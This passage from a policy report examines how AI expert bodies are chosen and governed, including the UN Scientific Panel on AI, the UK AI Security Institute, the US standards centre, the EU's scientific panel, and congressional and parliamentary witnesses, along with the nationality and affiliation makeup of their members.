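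### Eight months of bargaining

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. In February 2025 the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, proposed a structure like that of the IPCC (Group of 77, 2025). The panel would have a plenary of government representatives, and states would elect a bureau, or leadership group, with seats shared fairly among regions. Independent scientists, nominated through a process like the IPCC's, would do the assessments in working groups.

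In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), Costa Rica and Spain suggested open nominations under a selection committee instead of this plan. In March the Group of 77 said it "strongly rejects" such a committee, arguing that states should elect the bureau and that scientists should be selected on set criteria within the Group's proposed structure.

The drafts then changed several times. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarised two of them in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Negotiators amended the June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), in a third revision later that month and a fourth in July.

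| Text (2025) | Who would choose the members | Governments' part in nominating and choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | Not specified |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints a 20-member Expert Committee, and the Assembly elects a 40-member Advisory Committee | Elect the Advisory Committee, which contributes to work that the Expert Committee leads |
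| First revision, 15 May | A 20-member appointment committee picks 40 panel members | Nominate and elect half of the appointment committee |
| Second revision, June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them | Their nominations, and those of others, receive "due consideration" |
| Third revision, June | As in the second revision, with at most two members per nationality | As in the second revision |
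| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before, but the limit of two applies to affiliation instead of nationality | No mention of governments' nominations |
| Resolution, 26 August | As before, with the limit of two applying to both nationality and affiliation | Their nominations receive "due consideration" |

The May draft came closest to the Group's position. It would have created a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give the panel input. By June, the draft no longer included the plenary or the appointment committee.

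Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the Group, writes in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations that the developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and more involvement in nominating experts. He says the richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Because Oweke represented one side, his account of the other needs some support. The Group's own statements confirm what it asked for. The drafts fit his account of the richer countries' resistance, since the plenary appeared in May and was gone within weeks, but they do not show who had it removed.

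The Group argued that a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and therefore several tiers with defined roles for states and scientists. The argument has some force for countries that have little other influence over AI. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who now co-chairs the panel, told the Assembly in June 2026 that the Global South knows what it means to depend on systems it did not build, cannot inspect and does not control, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

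The other side was concerned about independence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that, after the members' appointment, the EU's representative called the panel's scientific excellence and independence "essential to its legitimacy". Both sides therefore appealed to legitimacy, which the Group based on the participation of states and the Europeans on independence from them.

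To encourage political buy-in, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which an Advisory Council could amend the panel's reports by a two-thirds majority, with dissenting opinions noted. The resolution does not include such a council.

The developing countries lost the plenary, the elected bureau and their half of the appointment committee, but they won a clause on governments' nominations. That clause was still missing from the text on 17 July and returned in the final version 40 days later. The Assembly also appoints the members and hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. The Group of 77 joined the consensus when the resolution passed, but said its flexibility did not mean it had given up its priorities, including "meaningful participation in nomination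 processes".

Letting governments nominate experts could make the panel's judgement better or worse. A small country's science ministry may know every AI researcher there, including capable people unknown to reviewers in New York or Geneva, but it may also prefer researchers who cause it no trouble. Instructing selectors to consider governments' nominations without being bound by them is therefore sensible, provided they can tell whether a ministry chose someone for ability or for compliance.

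### The terms of the resolution

The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. In it the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 people for appointment. He had to select for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, and to consider candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. He could not choose UN employees or more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.

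The nationality limit stops a country with many AI researchers from dominating the panel. It would have allowed a panel drawn from only 20 countries, but the 40 people Guterres recommended represent 37, according to the list IISD published, and only China, Germany and the United States reached the limit. The affiliation limit stops any one company or university from supplying a large bloc, but it applies to each employer separately and does not limit the total number of members from industry.

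Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The June draft had only encouraged disclosure, and negotiators made it compulsory later that month. The disclosures gave reviewers information that does not appear on a published CV, but in its account the UN does not say whether they rejected anyone because of it.

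### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The UN required applicants to submit a form and a CV of no more than three pages, both in English. The English-only rule is a little odd, since negotiators had at first wanted the panel to reflect linguistic diversity, though it must have made the applications easier to compare. Anyone who did not submit both documents was ineligible, so a government's nomination could not replace an application.

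The call covered three broad fields: the science of AI itself, its applications in areas such as health or industry, and related subjects such as ethics, law, public policy and risk assessment. The panel therefore defines AI expertise broadly. Ressa, for example, qualified with a Nobel Peace Prize and long experience with online disinformation, although she does not build or test AI systems. Anyone weighing a member's opinion should therefore ask which field it concerns.

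Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with communications technology; UNESCO, the education and science agency; and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Amandeep Gill heads. Guterres called their review independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* (2026), but these bodies have their own interests in AI policy. Oweke writes that UN entities compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds, and that governments wanted to shield the panel from this rivalry. The same three bodies now staff the panel's secretariat.

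The UN says reviewers first assessed all candidates for outstanding expertise. The selection of the final 40 then took account of disciplines, regions, gender, levels of development and governments' nominations. If the reviewers kept to this order, these other criteria affected only the choice among people who had already met the standard for expertise. The UN does not say how many people met it, so it is unclear how much the other criteria could have affected the selection.

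Gill described to journalists on 4 February 2026 how the people on the list were chosen. Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) summarises the criterion as "globally recognised expertise". The resolution's phrase is "outstanding expertise", so Gill's version shifts from knowledge to reputation. This may only be the loose language of a press briefing, but the reviewers had about three months to assess 2,600 applications and may well have relied on fame, which is quick to judge.

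The Assembly voted eight days after Guterres announced the list and had to accept or reject all 40 names together, which left the real choice with him. Ukraine's representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated, who he said manages a leading state-owned bank, and his delegation abstained on the entire list. If governments could have voted on each person, they might have stopped a weak or compromised candidate, but they might also have traded votes and struck off scientists whose findings they disliked.

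### What the UN has not published

The UN has published the criteria, the number of applications and the names of the 40 members. Its account of the process omits reviewers' scores, a shortlist, the reasons for choosing any member, and how many members governments had nominated. Outsiders know about the Russian nomination because Ukraine's representative complained about it. The United States objected to the panel as a whole, and its delegate was among those who criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, Inquirer Plus reported.

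Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Applicants may not want their employers to know that they applied, and referees are more candid when their comments stay private. But the UN could publish totals without naming anyone. If it gave the number of applicants from each region and the number who met the merit standard, outsiders could see whether regional balance had lowered the panel's quality. If it also gave the number of government nominees among the applicants and among the 40 members, they could estimate how much "due consideration" helped those nominees.

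The UN has not published the members' declarations of interest either. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel names its funders but not the amounts they gave, and they call for itemised declarations from every member. Virginia Dignum herself served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual disclosures. The IPCC keeps its members' disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them.

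### Co-chairs and working methods

The panel's members elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Ressa as co-chairs at an online meeting on 3 March 2026. One co-chair had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, but the British government commissioned him for that role.

The resolution covers selection in some detail but includes almost none of the rules for the panel's later work, such as how members should weigh evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on fuller rules and adopted a vague text to reach a deal. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides these matters. The British representative urged the new panel's members to agree on procedures, including for differences of opinion, and publish them. Guterres later told the panel at its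 first meeting to establish its own working methods within months.

Bengio described the methods the panel had adopted to the Assembly on 19 June. The panel set up seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and members ranked the groups and chose where they could contribute most. Each group has a volunteer facilitator with no extra say in decisions. An editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group handles urgent questions about the text. All panel members can attend any group's meetings and read its drafts.

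These arrangements amount to a second selection, in which members largely choose their own roles. This probably favours people with time, because the post is unpaid and most members had two or three meetings a week in the months before the deadline. An academic with a light teaching load or a company researcher with a sympathetic employer can manage that more easily than someone who runs a department with few staff.

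The panel released a preliminary report in July, and Bengio said the first full annual report would follow in 2027. Tucker and colleagues found no explanation in the preliminary report, or in the documents on the panel's organisation, of how members decide the content when they disagree. The panel may still write a rule for this. The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

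### The rules side by side

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN's assessment has rules much like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The British government did say that best practice at bodies like the IPCC had inspired its principles for the Safety Report, and the Group of 77 wanted the UN to follow the IPCC's structure.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC |
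|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | The chair recruits writers; governments nominate the Expert Advisory Panel | Anyone could apply; governments could also nominate | Governments and observer organisations |
| Who decides | The chair, for writers and senior advisers | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints it | The bureau of each working group |
| Who approves the text | The chair under the 2024 rules; the chair and writers jointly in the 2026 edition's account | The panel itself, without UN approval | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report |
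| How dissent is handled | The chair decides; advisory panel members may have their view noted | No published rule | Delegates negotiate the summary until they agree, and authors check changes against the full report |
| Who sees members' interests | Readers see affiliations | The UN receives full disclosures | A standing committee reviews confidential disclosures |
| Who sets the working rules | The UK government published them | The panel | Member states in plenary |

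Governments can influence an assessment by choosing the people involved or by approving the text. At the IPCC they have some influence over both. In the Safety Report their influence is limited to nominating advisers and the right to a footnote. The UN's member states have a formal role in choosing people but none in approving the text, which may help explain why they fought so hard over nominations.

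If Bengio misjudges which writers are sound, their errors can spread through the whole Safety Report, and the only formal dissent comes from advisers who did not write it. If the UN's reviewers choose a few members badly, the other members can outvote or ignore them. But a panel with no agreed way of handling disagreement may also drop a correct minority view without recording it. The Safety Report's rules, if they still apply, would at least preserve a minority view from a government's nominee.

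### Powers on paper and choices in practice

Founding documents are good evidence of formal powers. They show that no government could remove a sentence from the first Safety Report, and that only people on the Secretary-General's list could join the UN panel. Successive drafts also show what governments wanted and what they gave up, which is harder to learn from a finished text.

The written rules are poor evidence of how people used the powers they were given. The resolution directed the Secretary-General to draw on capacities from across the UN system for the secretariat, including an inter-agency group on AI. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted the digital office to run the secretariat. That office now coordinates it, with ITU and UNESCO among its partners, and the resolution does not forbid this. Similarly, the Safety Report's rules give Bengio the final decision on writers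 but do not show how often he followed the secretariat's advice or who declined his invitations.

None of the appointing bodies has to release the invitations, review notes and correspondence with governments that would answer such questions. The UN panel's choices are especially hard to assess because the Assembly never defined "due consideration". The panel's list of members would have complied with the resolution whether governments had nominated all 40 or none.

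## How national institutes, the European Union and legislatures choose theirs

National governments can also employ experts directly. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in June 2026. An employer can learn more about candidates than the UN's reviewers could from 2,600 short CVs, for example by having them solve a problem in front of someone who knows the answer. If people who know the field run the interviews, a job at a safety institute may be better evidence of competence than a seat on a panel. But employees depend on the government for their salaries and on their superiors for permission to publish.

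### Britain: from taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced £100 million for an AI taskforce. Two months later his government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to chair it. The taskforce was modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and was to have the same agility and delegated authority, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government introduced Hogarth as an AI expert, but his job was more like a company founder's, since he had to recruit scientists into the civil service quickly.

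Hogarth announced an external advisory board that September. Its members included Bengio, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a notice from the trade association techUK. Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also joined, and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, was vice-chair. Hogarth explained in his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that the board combined AI researchers with security officials because some risks from leading systems involve national security.

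The Independent reported that the government said it had chosen the board after "robust due diligence". Due diligence usually means checking someone for conflicts of interest and embarrassments, so the statement doesn't show that anyone compared the members with other candidates. Keast-Butler probably got her place because of the office she held, much as a government's nominee to the Safety Report does.

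The taskforce's director, Oliver Ilott, had run Sunak's domestic private office. Eleven weeks into the work, the taskforce said its researchers had over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI, ten times what the government had before. The list of their previous employers, which Computer Weekly quoted, is more informative than this total, which reveals little about any one person. Besides the developers Microsoft and DeepMind, the list includes three organisations that mainly study how AI could go wrong: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. People who joined from these three had probably already decided that the dangers of AI were worth devoting a career to.

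Lower pay probably strengthens this tendency. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with drawing top technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies. People who accept a pay cut to test AI models have less financial reason to favor the companies, but they are also more likely than their former colleagues to think the risks are large. Their views matter little when the institute reports that a model completed a particular cyberattack, because others can repeat the test, but matter more when staff estimate how likely a catastrophe is, which no experiment can settle.

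### Three prime ministers and one chair

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept both the institute and Hogarth after winning the general election in July 2024, and in February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. Later that year Ilott moved to a senior post in the institute's parent department. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His background fitted the new name, but the security services had been close to the institute from the start through Keast-Butler's seat on the board.

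Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the institute's parent department. The government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Hogarth, still the chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

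Three of the institute's senior posts changed hands within about two months. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August, and Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. In September Jade Leung announced that she would give up her two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, but she stayed on as vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her decision to personal circumstances.

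These changes don't look like a purge. Beaumont had only been an interim director, and de Zoete had helped to set the institute up. Burnikell had been head of safety in the 2023 taskforce, according to his official UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Promoting people from the founding group preserved knowledge that a new government could easily have lost. But the people now in charge helped to choose the original approach, so they may be slow to notice its flaws.

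None of the three directors made his name as an AI researcher. The leading scientists in June 2026 were Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. A minister briefed by the director therefore gets a capable generalist's account of the scientists' findings. This is normal in government, but caveats can be lost in the extra step.

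The institute also appoints outside experts to advise the Alignment Project, its grant programme for research on keeping AI systems to their intended behaviour. The advisory board includes Bengio and the computer scientists Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), and grants go up to £1 million. The advisers therefore help to decide which researchers will have the publications and reputations that future selectors look for.

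The institute has no legal power to make AI companies share models, so all its testing before release depends on their goodwill. Even staff with no financial ties to a developer may therefore have a reason not to offend it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through these tests, so the arrangement hasn't stopped it from finding problems, but it might affect how bluntly the institute describes them in public.

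### The American centre and its directors

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary chose its leaders, as she could for any office in her department. Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists later additions, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became head of AI safety, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher.

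Kelly resigned after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. That June the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

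The 2026 search for a director shows how little protection the post has. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced him within days with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. However, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, says the government ousted Burns four days into the job. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) adds that many people believe the cause was the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The motive is uncertain, because Khanna is a political opponent and offers this as other people's belief.

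Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna cites reports that the White House forced Fall out. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

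By then the White House had come closer to running the centre. In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration would move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Khanna asked why the government had reportedly blocked the centre's assessments of models.

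Some observers see advantages in this, since officials close to the president may have more influence and could perhaps get the centre a larger budget. It now has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. But readers can learn less from a body that needs political permission to publish. If the centre would stay silent whether its tests went well or badly, its silence is no evidence that the models are safe. The staff may be as competent as before, and officials who see the unpublished results can still benefit from their expertise.

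### The EU's panel of sixty

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set up a scientific panel to support enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI. A Commission regulation of March 2025 sets out the details, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises both texts. The panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each must have current scientific, technical or socio-technical knowledge relevant to enforcing the Act, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work carefully and impartially.

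Under the nationality rules, every EU member state and every country of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) should have at least one expert, none may have more than three, and at least 80% of the panel must come from these countries. Meeting the minimum for each country takes up about half the seats, and candidates for those seats compete mainly against compatriots. The danger described earlier, that a region has few strong applicants, is therefore real for the smallest countries. The Commission can recruit well-known specialists from the rest of the world for up to 12 seats.

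The independence rule is stricter than the UN's. During their term, members may not be employed by or have a contract with a provider of general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Former employees may serve, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The European Commission (2025) asked applicants to declare any interest that might compromise their independence, including interests held by close family. It publishes members' declarations with their biographies, so outsiders can judge the screening, which they cannot do for the UN panel.

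A separate body, the Advisory Forum, gathers the views of industry, civil society and academia, so the Commission doesn't need to give companies seats on the scientific panel for the sake of representation. This seems sensible, because it is harder to exclude people with interests in the subject from a panel that has to represent those interests.

Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and the European Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. That was eight and a half months after applications closed, almost three times as long as the UN's reviewers had, though it is unclear from the published accounts how much of that time was spent assessing candidates. The Commission says on its page about the panel that it preferred the under-represented gender when candidates were equally qualified. By a count of its list, 50 members are from EU and EFTA countries and ten,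 including Bengio, are from elsewhere. Every EU member state has at least one member, and seven states have three. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as chair.

The University of Cambridge noted that five members are current or former members of one of its research centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so the nationality limit did not stop all five from being chosen. The UN's limit of two people per affiliation might have applied to the three current members of the centre, but not to the two former members. The formula for correlated errors suggests that people who worked together may add less independent judgement than one would expect from five nationalities. But the centre is one of the few places that has studied AI risk for years, and excluding its people would deprive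 the panel of that experience.

### Alerts

Unlike the other advisory bodies, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert could therefore be most useful for a model below that threshold that turns out to be more capable than its training computation suggests.

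A simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, which must identify the provider and set out the facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, request measures or designate the model as a systemic risk, which brings further duties for the provider. The panel can raise an alert without the Commission's permission, but the Commission decides whether to act.

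If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The lower threshold suits this task because 20 members who suspect a problem may be right even if the other 40 disagree, and documents might settle the matter. However, the Commission's AI Office may refuse the request. The Commission also selected the panel's members, so Turner's worry about experts whose main audience is the government that appointed them still partly applies.

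As of 5 November 2026, the Commission's page about the panel listed no alert. Members sign a declaration of confidentiality, so an alert might not become public immediately. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve AI. The meeting was not an alert and gave the Commission no new powers. The panel had existed for only five months, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence of whether it is willing to send one.

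### Fair balance in American law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs outside advisers to US agencies. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs. It also calls for safeguards against improper influence by the appointing authority or special interests. Meetings are normally open, and a committee generally expires after two years unless the government renews it.

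The Act leaves "fairly balanced" undefined, and courts have struggled to enforce it, so an administration that appoints a lopsided committee faces little legal risk. In 1989 consumer groups lost a case in the federal appeals court in Washington over a food-safety committee that had no consumer advocates. In separate opinions, one of the three judges thought the committee was balanced, another thought courts had no standard by which to decide, and the third would have ruled for the consumer groups.

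The rule also concerns viewpoints, not knowledge, so a committee could satisfy it with one uninformed person from each side. At its best, the rule would reduce shared errors and make the advice easier for the losing side to accept.

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden ordered the creation of the Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen were company executives, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the heads of Microsoft and Google's parent company. Three held public office, and the other six came from universities, civil rights groups and research organisations. The board was to advise on using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports, so the heads of Delta Air Lines and an oil company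 had relevant knowledge. But the companies whose products the board would discuss had far more seats than their critics. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires balanced membership, may not have bound the board, because the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary exempt committees from it.

The board lasted less than a year because its members' official status depended on the Biden administration. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

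Trump's main outside advisers on AI now sit on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which covers all of science. The members he named in March 2026 included Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. One co-chair is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI and crypto "czar". The Associated Press notes that his expertise was in technology investment, not the technical evaluation of models. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), he has backed AI company leaders' warnings and the idea of a slowdown, which suggests that he wants more than reassurance.

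The president has asked this council for a report on AI risks. Its members from Nvidia and Meta know a great deal about how companies build and sell AI, but they also stand to gain or lose fortunes depending on how the government responds. A warning of serious risks would be strong evidence, much stronger than a reassuring report, because it would go against several members' interests.

### California's working group

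A governor can choose experts more informally than a president. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. At the same time, he announced that he would seek advice from Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments on it and issued the final version in June.

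All three were eminent, and the governor chose them without an open call. Their report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders assess developers' claims. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 a month before the governor vetoed it, so a sceptic could have expected the group to justify the veto. Because the group seemed unlikely to favour regulation, supporters of a new law could cite its report more effectively than one by the old bill's allies.

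State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, drew on the group's report when he wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Legislators adopted only part of the group's advice. The report had made a case for outside assessment, but the law does not require independent audits.

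### Who gets to testify

Witnesses may serve as experts for the shortest time, sometimes only a morning. In the US Congress, a committee's chair controls the invitations, and the majority's staff find most of the witnesses. The minority's staff usually pick at least one. House and Senate rules support this by letting minority members call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask. Neither side has to advertise for candidates, so staff tend to start with people they already know of.

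The two Senate hearings of 2023 that introduced many legislators to the subject show how much depends on the choice of three witnesses. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair of a Judiciary subcommittee, ran them with its senior Republican, Josh Hawley. In May the subcommittee heard Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the kind of system Altman's company builds. In July it heard Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All three July witnesses had signed a statement that May saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They worked for different institutions and disagreed about much else, but none of them would have made the case against worrying about extinction.

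Later that year Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums" behind closed doors between September and December, inviting more than 150 people. The first brought Elon Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Bill Gates together with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Guests may speak more frankly without cameras, and critics could answer executives at the same table. But the organisers alone chose the guests, the minority's right to call witnesses did not apply, and the public could read only the written statements. In a committee hearing, outsiders can follow the exchange and notice who fails to answer, which Goldman thinks is one of the few signs a novice can use.

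British select committees usually consider a wider range of people. Members agree the questions for an inquiry and publish a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. The committee's clerks and specialist staff read the submissions and suggest people to question in person, and the members decide. Little-known people with good evidence therefore have some chance of being heard if they know about the call and have time to write. The committee also invites people who didn't submit anything, so prominent people keep their advantage.

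In 2026 the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade used this system to examine AI safety. It questioned developers and former employees of AI companies, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models. The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives to speaking up. Both groups know things academics can't easily find out, and both have biases, since people who leave a company over safety are likely to think worse of it than those who stay. Hearing them in one inquiry let the committee compare their accounts. It concluded in November that companies still judge for themselves whether their models meet their own safety thresholds.

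Ministers also choose experts to brief them privately. At the end of November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of select committees, that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He attributed this view to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also asked the institute to publish its briefing, which appeared as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Publication lets outside researchers challenge the experts and lets Parliament check whether the prime minister reported their advice accurately. His calls with Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, remained private apart from his own summary.

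### How easily a new government can remove them

| Experts | Who can end the role | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the US centre | The Commerce Secretary or the White House, at short notice | Burns lost the post within days; Fall left after three months |
| Members of a US advisory committee | The president or the head of the agency | Homeland Security ended every membership in January 2025 |
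| Staff of the UK institute | Ministers can move or close the institute, but staff have the usual employment rights | The institute survived two changes of prime minister and moved department in 2026 |
| Members of the EU panel | The Commission decides on renewal; a new national government cannot recall its nationals | First terms run until mid-2028 |
| Members of the UN Scientific Panel | No single government | Terms run until February 2029 |
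| California's working group | Nobody, since its work is finished | Its advice survives in SB 53 |
| Legislative witnesses | A new chair can stop inviting them | Their testimony stays on the record |

Part of the difference is legal. Abolishing the EU panel would take an amendment to the AI Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states' governments. The American centre and the British institute depend on ministers' decisions, and British ministers have so far been gentler. A future prime minister could do to the institute what Trump's administration did to the Homeland Security board.

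Advisers who can be dismissed at short notice have a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. Long terms reduce that pressure, but they also protect incompetent members. The EU's two-year terms are a reasonable compromise, though a member who wants a second term still has to please the Commission.

Legislators in both countries have proposed putting more of this into law. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that includes a section on the American centre's director and provides for a study of whether the centre should become a separate agency. In Britain, the Commons committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, with legal powers to pause training and block the release of models. The institute would continue to give ministers technical evidence.

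## Who is actually chosen: nationality, employer, funding and overlap

Two members of the UN Scientific Panel are listed as US nationals, but at least seven work in the United States. The selection rules limit how many members may share a nationality or employer, but not how many may work in one country. An account of who sits on these bodies has to include members' workplaces, employers and funders as well as their nationalities.

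In these counts, each person appears once, under the first current post given in the official list that names them. Founding an institution counts as a post only if the person still runs it. People whose entry gives no employer or no place of work count as unknown, even if those details would be easy to look up.

### Passports and workplaces

The UN counts 19 women, 21 men and 37 nationalities on its panel. Co-chair Maria Ressa repeated the figure of 37 to reporters in July, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), but it depends on counting only one nationality per member. Ressa is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, but the UN lists her only as Filipino. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer already fill the two places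 open to Americans, so counting Ressa's US citizenship would put the United States over the limit.

For 35 of the 40 members, the biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page either state where the person works or name an employer whose location is obvious.

| Region of nationality | Members | Work in their own country | Work abroad | Place not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
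| Asia | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Europe, North America, Australia, Israel and Türkiye | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 13 | 5 |
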